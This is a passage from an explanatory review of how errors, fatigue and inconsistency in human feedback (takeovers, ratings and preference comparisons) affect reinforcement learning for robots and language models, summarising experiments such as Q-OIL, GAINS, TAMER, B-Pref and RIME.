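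Q-OIL, their method, therefore treats corrections as suggestions. It gives the agent a small bonus for the actions a person takes, to encourage the agent to try them. The agent also keeps a second set of estimates without the bonus and uses these to judge how good the next situation is. Otherwise, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence.

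Four people then trained simulated robots on two tasks with six methods, and Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger had some success, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. These failures don't contradict the perfect score of Luo and colleagues' memory-card robot, which had 32,000 steps and an expert operator. On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. However, one person did all the training on the three main tasks.

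Studies like this are slow, so researchers often test their methods on simulated trainers instead. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked which kind of simulated trainer would produce the same ranking of the six methods as the four people had. The ranking matched exactly when the simulated trainer was likely to take over whenever the robot's estimated chance of success had risen too little over the last few steps, and used a half-trained agent to make corrections. Tests with a simulated trainer that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and tests with one that took over at random moments made HIL-SERL's method look better than it had with people.

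Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the match covers only two tasks and four people, and the researchers had tuned the simulated trainer on human data. The simulated trainer was also poor at predicting individual takeovers. On new data, only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted matched a real one, compared with 8.4 per cent for random guesses. A simulated trainer like this may be good enough for choosing between methods, but it doesn't reproduce what a particular person will do.

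Takeovers are hard to predict partly because people don't time them consistently. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when to take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, or about 33 actions at HIL-SERL's ten decisions a second.

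GAINS is a method for learning from such inconsistent signals. Like RLIF, it penalises the action just before a takeover. It estimates the whole range of rewards likely to follow an action, not only the average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22 per cent higher than RLIF's. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from coping better with human timing. On a box-arranging task, the success rate clearly fell when the researchers replaced the range with an average, but it also fell by 30.7 per cent when they undid a separate change to the way the method learns from large rewards.

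Takeovers can also be consistently late. A robot that copies them may learn to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them, like the agent that copies a safety driver's last-moment braking. In the experiments of *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, delays occurred naturally because some supervisors didn't react in time and others waited to see whether the agent would recover. Agents learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. To correct for this, the method has supervisors estimate how late they were and uses their estimates to work out which earlier situations the agent should avoid. This reduced crashes in simulation.

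People with more robot experience may wait longer before intervening. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let them step in once per recording. Novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle. People who knew more about robots gave it more time to solve the problem alone. The robot wasn't learning from them, so the study can't show which group's timing would be better for training.

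*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that letting a robot explore on its own, within safe limits, often works better than guiding it frequently. It recommends that the operator complete the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator should leave it alone until time runs out, and give another full demonstration only after five failures in a row. This advice comes from training with a single operator, and people find it hard to follow strictly.

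### Which errors average out

As with the combination lock, asking the same trainer again cancels only random errors, and asking other trainers helps only if they make different mistakes. The table applies this reasoning to the errors above, but studies have directly tested only some of its entries.

| Error | More feedback from the same person | Feedback from more people | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
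| Different answers to the same clip | Helps | Helps | Count small differences as ties |
| Scattered takeover times | Helps | Helps | Estimate a range of outcomes |
| Personal use of the rating scale | Doesn't help | Helps | Rescale each person's ratings |
| Standards that rise as the agent improves | Doesn't help | Helps only if people's standards change differently | Compare ratings from the same few seconds, or use COACH |
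| Reaction delay | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Shift ratings back in time |
| Late takeovers | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Ask how late each one was |
| Too much praise | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Compare actions instead of adding up ratings |
| Praise for the next action | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Provide a separate signal for hints |

Voting worked in the mazes, which suggests that many of the errors there were particular to individual trainers. Voting can't remove a habit that most trainers share, such as rewarding Sophie for something she hasn't done yet. Fixing such a habit requires changing the software or the instructions, however many people take part.

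Even when errors average out, a robot may need many corrections to overcome them. Suppose it could collect independent corrections for the same situation, each favouring one of two actions. If each correction favours the better action 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 25 corrections is right about 85 per cent of the time. If each is right only 51.8 per cent of the time, as for the least accurate participant in the Q-OIL study, the robot needs about 800 corrections to do as well.

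## Does trainer fatigue spoil the guidance?

Trainers who rate an agent while it acts tend to give a lot of feedback at first and much less later. In the largest study to record this pattern, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, most of them children, trained TAMER agents to play Infinite Mario, a benchmark based on the video game. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, counted how many of every 200 steps received feedback. The count rose early in training and then fell sharply in all four versions of the experiment.

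A drop in feedback does no harm if it happens because the agent has learned to play well. But if the trainer is tired, the agent may stop improving too soon or learn from increasingly inaccurate ratings.

### Tired, bored or no longer needed

A tired trainer still wants to help but can't judge as well or as often. A bored trainer could judge perfectly well but is thinking about something else. In the third case the trainer is alert and willing, but the agent rarely needs correcting and its good habits no longer earn praise. These explanations make different predictions:

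| Change | Tired trainer | Bored trainer | Agent needs less correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer takes a rest | More feedback | More feedback, at least briefly | No change |
| The screen shows progress or a rival's score | Feedback still declines | More feedback | Little change |
| The agent starts to play badly | Little change | Perhaps more feedback | More feedback |
| Time passes | Ratings get less accurate | Ratings get less accurate | Ratings stay accurate |

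The accuracy of the trainer's ratings matters most for the agent's learning, but the TAMER studies give only indirect evidence about it. They mainly measured how many ratings trainers gave and how well the resulting agents played.

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents* (2012), tested whether trainers deliberately stop teaching once the agent seems good enough. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were only critiquing a recording. The agents learned from both groups. If trainers do stop for this reason, the second group should have given feedback for longer, because they didn't think they were teaching. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback throughout and produced equally good agents, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

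This is weak evidence against the idea that trainers deliberately stopped. The instructions asked both groups to press a key whenever the agent made a good or bad move, which left them little room to decide that they had taught it enough.

### Keeping trainers interested

If trainers stop because they are bored, a more interesting screen should keep them training longer. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, had 51 volunteers train Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Those who saw a bar graph of the lines cleared in each game trained for 2.2 times as long as those without a graph and gave 1.7 times as much feedback. A graph doesn't make people less tired, so many of those without one had probably stopped because they lost interest. But the volunteers could rest whenever they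 wanted, so the experiment provides little evidence about tiredness in one long session.

Other volunteers saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty about each move, which was high when the board looked unlike any that the trainer had already rated. They gave 3.9 times as much feedback as people without a graph, yet their agents cleared an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 without a graph and 1,242 with the score graph. The differences in lines cleared could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that the trainers pressed keys to shrink the uncertainty bar and paid less attention to whether their ratings were right.

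In the museum, some visitors could also see the scores and ranks of family or friends training agents beside them. An earlier report on the same visitors, *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), found that this competition increased feedback slightly, but found no significant difference in final scores between any two groups. The 2016 analysis took all four groups together and found that competition did improve learning, mostly for the best trainers. The extra feedback came in the first 1,000 steps, and feedback still declined sharply afterward.

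In a second experiment with 79 students, Knox and colleagues had the agent misbehave more often when a student's feedback became less frequent, by choosing a move it predicted the student would dislike. They expected this to get the student's attention. For comparison, one group's agents always made the move they rated best, and another group's agents misbehaved on a schedule copied from a different student's session.

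Across all the students, the agents' misbehaviour didn't significantly increase feedback. Among the 36 students whose training had worked reasonably well, agents that reacted to silence received more feedback than agents that always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant. This slightly supports the idea that trainers give less feedback when there is little to correct.

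But both kinds of misbehaving agent learned to play less well than the agents that always did their best, even though every agent played its best in the final test. Knox and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Ratings of bad moves don't help an agent choose between its best few moves, and misbehaviour may have frustrated the students into rating carelessly.

### What long watches do to attention

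Psychologists have studied a similar decline since the 1940s, using tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer and can measure accuracy directly. People who watch for occasional signals, such as blips on a radar screen, miss more of them as time goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount how Norman Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or remove it, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. The telephone call's success fits boredom better than tiredness, because a call provides little rest.

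Klein and Feltmate also summarise a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. People's ability to tell signals from non-signals fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations between the start and end of a monitoring session, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. The average drop ranged from 0.38 to 0.91 among the kinds of task with at least seven conditions, so it's hard to predict the drop for someone rating a robot.

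Researchers still disagree about how much of the decrement comes from a reduced ability to tell signals from non-signals and how much from a growing reluctance to respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that reluctance explains much of the decline and depends on motivation and effort. A reluctant trainer would press fewer keys and take over the controls later, but would still give the agent ratings as good as before, while a trainer who had become worse at telling good actions from bad would give it wrong ratings.

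With preference comparisons, the trainer has to answer every question, so reluctance matters less, but the trainer may still get worse at telling the options apart. In a 1963 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people got worse at detecting a brief pause in a moving clock hand even when they were forced to choose an answer.

Researchers have recently used experiments to try to separate tiredness from something close to boredom. One theory is that watching uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Another is that the resource is still there but people gradually divert it to other thoughts. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, reasoned that telling people their scores could improve performance under either theory, but could stop the decline only under the second.

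In the experiment, 595 students watched characters flash on a screen for 40 milliseconds each and pressed a key for every zero. After each block of trials, everyone had a ten-second pause, and half the students also saw their accuracy. Over nine minutes, the performance of students who didn't see their scores fell by an average of 0.60 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of these students got worse. Students who saw their scores didn't decline on average, partly because they improved after the first block. From the second block onwards they declined, but only about half as much as the others.

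When Robison and colleagues doubled the length of the task to 18 minutes, the declines were 1.09 without scores and 0.40 with them. These results favour diverted attention over exhaustion as the explanation. However, a third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from seeing scores. Those students performed better overall, but their accuracy and motivation still fell over the 18 minutes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause of the decrement is still unsettled after more than 75 years of research.

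Trainers may not be affected as much as these students were. Someone comparing two clips can usually rewatch them and take their time answering, whereas a moment's inattention is enough to miss a character that flashes for 40 milliseconds. But an operator who supervises a robot for hours, ready to take over, has a job much more like a radar watch.

### Labelling for weeks

Labelling large amounts of data can take much longer than a laboratory session. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.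 Any two of the students agreed about 94 per cent of the time at first and about 70 per cent at the end.

The students also began to give the same label in longer runs, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 identical labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, with the clearest increase for two of the three students. Perfectly careful labelling of tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 on average, given this dataset's final mix of labels. Longer runs could therefore also come from an annotator receiving more neutral tweets or developing a preference for one label.

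Speed was a poor warning sign of lower agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, but the students agreed just as often on tweets they had labelled quickly. Speed increased most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, so practice probably explains that increase.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. In the last batch the average gap was over 20 days. The later batches also coincided with tests, assignment deadlines and preparations for the end of the semester. Tiredness, other work or the time gaps themselves could have reduced agreement, and three people are too few to separate these causes. The near-perfect agreement within a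 minute may also mean that the students sat together and discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from one another.

Strain could also change many raters' judgements in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who compare chatbot answers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If strained raters supply 20 per cent of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by three points, for example from 50 to 53 per cent. The rise is the same however many labels the company collects.

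These numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters. They make five predictions and propose a way to look for the effect in the answers of publicly available models. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing it would require companies' private data, because datasets available to outside researchers usually lack the raters' time on task, breaks and workload.

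### When a label is a coin flip

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simpler model of inattention. With probability η the trainer considers the question properly, and otherwise the answer is a coin flip. Suppose that a trainer who pays attention is always right. A coin flip is wrong half the time, so the error rate is

(1 − η) / 2.

At the start of a session, the trainer attends to 95 per cent of the questions and makes errors on 2.5 per cent. If attention falls to 75 per cent by the end, the error rate rises fivefold to 12.5 per cent.

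In the 20-link combination lock, with one judgement per link, this kind of fatigue reduces the chance of a fully correct path from 60 to 7 per cent. For close comparisons, the agent needs about 60 per cent more answers to learn as much as it did before the trainer tired. More labels can make up for both losses, so the fatigue increases the number of labels needed but doesn't limit what the agent can learn.

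To monitor attention, Liu and colleagues propose showing people some questions twice. Let c be the chance that someone who is paying attention changes their answer the second time. Their formula for the chance of two matching answers is then equivalent to

½ + η(½ − c).

If c is zero, the fall in attention from 95 to 75 per cent reduces the rate of matching answers from 97.5 to 87.5 per cent. A company would notice that drop after about a hundred repeated questions.

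Real preferences are much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot answers to their own questions, one of which drew on personal details that the chatbot had stored. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of their choices without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had originally found one answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had found it only slightly better.

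This retest measures consistency, not fatigue, because the first session took only about 30 minutes and the participants then had three days to rest. But it shows how easily someone could mistake ordinary inconsistency for inattention. If c were zero, 68 per cent agreement would mean that the participants had paid attention to only 36 per cent of the questions, but more plausibly they paid attention and changed their minds.

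If attentive people change 32 per cent of their answers, the same fall in attention reduces the share of matching answers only from about 67 to 64 per cent. Detecting this drop reliably would take well over a thousand repeated questions from each period. Repeated questions can therefore reveal fatigue when the answers are obvious, but they work poorly when the choice is close.

### How rarely researchers measure fatigue

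*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examined 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people's feedback trained robots. Five measured cognitive load, usually with a questionnaire. Eight counted how much feedback people gave, two checked whether it was correct, and one looked at its timing. The review included only studies that measured effects on people as well as on the robot, so researchers in the wider field probably measure cognitive load even less often.

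An experiment in the same work shows why counting feedback isn't enough. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot carried the crates to and from a conveyor belt. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question popped up after every third crate the robot delivered to the belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

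People who received prompts gave 9.2 ratings on average, compared with 5.2 for people who chose their own moments, and the two groups reported no clear difference in mental load. But 93 per cent of the prompted group's ratings were positive, against 78 per cent in the other group. Unprompted ratings also matched people's reported sense of safety much more closely. One possible reason is that the prompts appeared just after the robot had finished a delivery, when there was little to complain about. Prompts can therefore keep the amount of feedback high while making each rating less informative, and a steady number of ratings does not prove that a trainer is still paying attention.

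Each session in this experiment lasted at most 15 minutes. The Deep TAMER trainers also had 15 minutes, and GUIDE's 50 participants gave feedback for about ten minutes. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the vigilance decrement, the decline in sustained attention over time, typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. Most training experiments therefore end before the full decrement would appear.

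HIL-SERL's operators supervised their robots for one to six hours, long enough for tiredness to matter. But they were supposed to intervene less as the robots improved, so if they intervened less because they were tired and missing mistakes, this could look like progress.

Measurements of workload across sessions are especially rare. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people operated robots by remote control and filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Their overall workload was low, but mental demand was about 15 per cent higher in the second session. The researchers suggest that people might need breaks during longer use. The increase could be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among tests on several parts of the questionnaire. The participants also weren't training the robots.

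### An experiment that would isolate fatigue

Researchers could separate the three explanations by using recorded clips instead of a learning agent. Recordings don't improve, so an improving agent couldn't be the reason trainers give less feedback. Each trainer would compare pairs of clips for two hours and answer every question, which would also keep the number of answers constant. In most pairs, one clip should be obviously better, such as a robot arm pressing a button rather than missing it.

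The experiment needs two sets of 100 pairs of clips. Half the trainers would see set A in the first half hour and set B in the last, and the other half would see set B first, with the pairs in random order within each set. The researchers could then compare accuracy on the same pairs between trainers who saw them early and trainers who saw them late, without anyone remembering an earlier answer. A few pairs could appear twice for the same person to measure consistency.

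Trainers would also need different working conditions, assigned at random:

- one group works for two hours without stopping;
- another takes a ten-minute break every half hour;
- a third takes no breaks but regularly sees its own accuracy.

If accuracy falls in the first group and only breaks prevent this, tiredness is the likely cause. If seeing their scores prevents the fall just as well, the trainers were probably bored. The third group, which sees its scores, is necessary because breaks also relieve boredom. Comparing the groups also accounts for the effect of practice, which could hide fatigue by making all the trainers more accurate as the session goes on.

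If attention fell from 95 to 75 per cent, a typical trainer would make two or three mistakes in the first 100 pairs and 12 or 13 in the last 100, a difference large enough to see in one person. If it fell only to 90 per cent, each trainer would make just two or three extra mistakes. But 50 trainers together would make about 125 mistakes in their first 100 pairs and 250 in their last 100, which is also a clear difference.

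Yu and colleagues' study, in which workers unknowingly rated the same clips twice, came fairly close to this design. But the clips totaled only ten minutes of video, and the study had no comparison group with scheduled breaks.

To test whether fatigue harms the agent, researchers would then train one reward model on the early answers and another on the same number of late answers, and use each to train an agent. If the late answers produce a worse agent, the researchers could add more late answers and retrain the reward model and agent. Errors from random lapses of attention should average out, so the second agent should then perform as well as the first. If it doesn't, the tired trainers have probably changed what they reward, and the developer would need rested trainers rather than more answers from tired ones.

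## What simulated trainers show about error rates and amounts of feedback

A two-hour fatigue experiment with three groups of 50 people would take 300 hours of their time and compare only three conditions. To compare many more, researchers usually replace the people with a simulated trainer, a program that gives feedback and makes mistakes at a rate they choose. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) point out in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that real trainers differ in accuracy, delay, availability and knowledge all at once, which makes it hard to isolate any one effect. Using a program, they varied only the amount of feedback and trained 1,100 agents to control simulated robot arms. On the most complex arm, many agents took about two million steps to reach their first plateau. A person judging every step, at one per second,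 would need 23 days without sleep to get one such agent to that point.

### A trainer who is usually wrong

Policy shaping treats a trainer's comments as evidence about which action is right, instead of as reward. In the version that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, called Advise, the trainer comments on a fraction L of the agent's actions, and each comment ("right" or "wrong") is correct with probability C. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the formula. If Δ is the number of "right" comments minus the number of "wrong" comments on an action in a given situation, the probability that the action is right is

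C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Each "right" comment multiplies the odds in the action's favour by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" comment divides them by the same number. If C is 0.8, two "right" comments give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 per cent. If C is 0.2, two "wrong" comments give the same probability, because a trainer who is wrong four times out of five is as informative as one who is right that often. A trainer provides no information only when C is 0.5, because the comments then leave the odds unchanged.

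The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales the products to add up to one. If its experience gives one of two actions a 30 per cent chance of being the better one, and the comments give it 94 per cent, the combined probability is 87 per cent.

All this requires the agent to know C. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), agents estimated C while learning a small version of Pac-Man. The simulated trainers commented on one action in five. With the estimate, a trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80 per cent of the time. When the software assumed a C of 0.8 for everyone, the unreliable trainers did severe harm. If a trainer who is right 20 per cent of the time comments ten times on a bad action, they will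 call it "right" about eight times, and the agent will calculate odds of 4,096 to 1 in the action's favour.

The agent estimates a trainer's reliability, C, by checking the comments against the actions that its own rewards favour. When there are only two actions, it can't estimate C from the comments alone, because a trainer who usually praises action A could be reliable or could be consistently praising the wrong action. With eight trainers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates all approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without trainers.

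A single C for each trainer poorly describes someone who is wrong only about particular things. The trainer who always misreads the same two links of the 20-link lock has a C of 0.9, so each comment shifts the odds by a factor of nine. After three comments on a misread link, the agent's odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the wrong action. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of situations. People who are wrong about nearly everything are presumably rare, so separate estimates would probably be more useful than the ability to learn from a trainer with a C of 0.2.

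### What wrong answers cost

For preference comparisons, the usual test is a set of simulated trainers from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*. The perfect trainer adds up the task's true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The others each have one peculiarity:

- one reverses 10 per cent of its answers at random;
- one chooses by chance, favouring the better clip more strongly when the difference is large;
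- one is short-sighted, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight;
- one skips the question if both clips are poor;
- one calls it a tie if the clips are about equally good.

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms they tested, often did badly when the trainer could give wrong answers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later reported PEBBLE's results on individual tasks, including results at higher error rates. The table shows total true reward for the two walking robots and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks.

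| Simulated trainer | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Calls close pairs ties | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 100% | 48% |
| 10% of answers reversed | 749 | 292 | 93% | 37% |
| 20% reversed | 490 | 171 | 22% | 20% |
| 30% reversed | 230 | 125 | 18% | 16% |

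The same error rate does much more damage on some tasks than on others. Reversing one answer in ten cuts the four-legged robot's score by more than half but barely affects performance on the button task, which collapses when one answer in five is reversed. Each figure averages only five runs, and results on the hammering task vary so much between runs that small differences mean little. Letting simulated trainers skip questions or call ties did no harm and may have helped, which suggests that human trainers should be free to decline a question instead of guessing.

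Errors also do more damage than the formula for the number of answers needed would predict. That number is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. An error rate of 20 per cent therefore requires about 1.8 times as many answers as one of 10 per cent, so doubling the answers should more than make up the difference. For the two-legged robot, doubling the answers at 20 per cent raised the score to 656, fairly close to the 749 at 10 per cent. On the button task, it raised the success rate only from 22 to 26 per cent, far below the 93 per cent reached with a 10 per cent error rate.

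One likely reason is that a large network can memorise individual wrong answers instead of averaging them out. Mistakes in the reward model can also add up over a long task. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by δ per step on average, the agent's estimates of future reward can be off by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times the average error per step. The agent then practises towards the wrong goal, and the next clips the trainer has to compare come from that practice.

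### Filtering out suspect answers

RIME, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, is designed to find and remove the wrong answers. It relies on the tendency of networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. If the reward model has learned these patterns and still gives a recorded answer a very low probability, the answer is probably a mistake.

RIME filters answers by the probability its reward model gives them. It reverses answers with a probability below one in a thousand, trains normally on those above a second threshold, and ignores those in between. The second threshold is low at first, because the reward model has had little training and the agent keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and it rises during training. By the end, it was 38 per cent for the two-legged robot and 49 per cent for the button task. RIME also trains the reward model before the first question,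 on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the filter doesn't start from random guesses.

With 30 per cent of answers reversed and twice the usual number of comparisons, RIME scored 741 on the two-legged robot, against PEBBLE's 431, and succeeded on the button task 80 per cent of the time, against PEBBLE's 22. At an error rate of 45 per cent, RIME failed on the two-legged robot even with ten times as many answers. This is unsurprising, because the formula for the number of labels needed gives 100 times as many.

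A filter like this should work best on isolated mistakes. If a trainer keeps making the same mistake, the reward model will learn it, and RIME may then discard the occasional correct answer as an error.

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. Each gave 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students disagreed with an expert-written reward nearly 40 per cent of the time, yet RIME's robots learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly beat PEBBLE's. RIME had failed to teach another robot to run when 40 per cent of the comparisons had simulated errors, even with 1,000 comparisons. The tasks differ, but the students' "errors" may also have been less harmful than random ones, since many may have been close calls or reasonable disagreements with the expert about what makes a good backflip.

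### How much feedback, and when

Earlier studies disagreed about how often a trainer should give feedback. Some found that more was better, some recommended a moderate amount, and some found that very frequent feedback delayed learning. Harnack and colleagues reproduced all three results in one series of experiments. Their agents learned to move the hands of two simulated robots, the small humanoid NAO and the industrial KUKA arm, to a target, and were rewarded only when the hand reached it. After a set share of moves, a program checked whether the hand had moved away from the target. If so, the agent undid the move and tried another.

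| Arm | Most helpful feedback rate early in training | Most helpful rate for the best final result |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | about 50% | 70% or more |
| NAO, 4 joints | 80–90% | no rate clearly helped, and 90% or more hurt |
| KUKA, 2 joints | about 20% | 20–50% |
| KUKA, 4 joints | 40–60% | no rate clearly helped |
| KUKA, 7 joints | about 20% | about 50% |

No single feedback rate was best, and the number of joints didn't predict which rate would be. Too much feedback could be worse than none for a long time. With the seven-joint arm, when the fastest-learning agents were missing only 10 per cent of targets, agents given feedback on 99 per cent of moves were missing 81 percentage points more than agents given none, and didn't catch up until much later.

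Harnack and colleagues suspect that constant correction makes practice too easy. The agent rarely sees what happens after a bad move, and then gets no correction in the test. The best early rates made the task only slightly easier, reducing an untrained agent's failures to between 78 and 95 per cent of the number without help. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the harm, because the researchers tuned the learning settings for agents without feedback.

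Changing the feedback rate during training can combine the advantages of different fixed rates. With the two-joint KUKA arm, agents that started with no feedback, moved to 50 per cent and finished at 99 per cent learned quickly and kept improving. But Harnack and colleagues chose that schedule after seeing how the fixed rates performed, and a trainer with a new task wouldn't have that information.

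SPARQ decides when to ask by watching the agent's progress. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent ask for help only when its performance gets worse or has stopped improving for a set time. After each request it must wait before asking again, and it has a fixed budget of requests. They tested it on a simulated arm that picks up a cube:

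| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random moments | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the amount of feedback without reducing success, but asking for feedback at random times did the same, so there was no sign that SPARQ's timing mattered. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at many different moments. They expect timing to matter more on harder tasks, which they haven't yet tested.

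In the *B-Pref* experiments, too, asking more questions early or saving more for later brought no large gain on most tasks. Choosing better questions did help. On the four-legged robot, agents learned more from comparisons whose outcome the reward model predicted with low confidence than from randomly chosen ones, even though more of the answers were ties. When a trainer's time is limited, choosing better questions may therefore help more than changing when they are asked.

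### Why the language-model results seem to disagree

Experiments with language models appear to conflict on how much error training can tolerate. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a growing share of the answers in four public datasets of preference comparisons and trained reward models of several sizes on the altered data. Accuracy barely changed until 30 to 40 per cent of the answers were wrong. At 30 per cent, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90 per cent of their best accuracy.

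Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, then trained the language model itself with DPO. They measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred its answer to the one the model gave before this training. Every increase in errors lowered the win rate. Ten more percentage points of error lowered it by less than ten points at error rates below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points at rates above 40 per cent.

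The two results are more similar than they look, since both show mild damage at low error rates and severe damage as the answers approach random guessing. Shen and colleagues' percentages also make the reward models look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50 per cent accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70 per cent, keeping 90 per cent of it leaves 63 per cent, and the model has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

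Much of the remaining difference comes from what the researchers measured. If careful people prefer answer A to answer B 90 per cent of the time, randomly reversing 30 per cent of their choices reduces this to 66 per cent. A reward model that learns the 66 per cent rate still ranks A first, so its accuracy doesn't change. Shen and colleagues found that their models' predictions similarly drifted towards 50 per cent without reversing.

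Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that it is all a reward model needs. But DPO training also depends on how strong the preference is. With the penalty for straying from the original model set to 1, ideal training on error-free feedback would multiply the likelihood of A relative to B by 9, while training on the feedback with errors would multiply it by only 1.9. The reward model passes the same accuracy test in both cases, but the trained language model improves much less when the feedback contains errors.

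The effect of feedback errors also depends on the data. Im and Li (2025) prove in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that accuracy can stay nearly perfect at high error rates if there are enough examples and the model's internal representations clearly separate the cases that need different answers. If the cases overlap, the number of examples needed grows with the error rate at least as fast as in the label-cost formula.

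They tested this by training models on two sets of questions, one about wanting to remove safety precautions and the other about "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). One 8-billion-parameter model separated the acausal trade set more than three times as widely as the safety set, and its accuracy on the acausal trade set held up at higher error rates. On the safety set, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as the error rate rose. Both tests measured accuracy, so the difference between accuracy and policy performance can't fully explain the conflicting results.

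### Random and repeated errors

Most of these experiments reverse every answer with the same probability. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that real mistakes depend on the question. For instance, people may make more errors when the answers are long, hard to read or close in quality. Xu and colleagues therefore give each comparison its own error rate, which their software estimates from such features.

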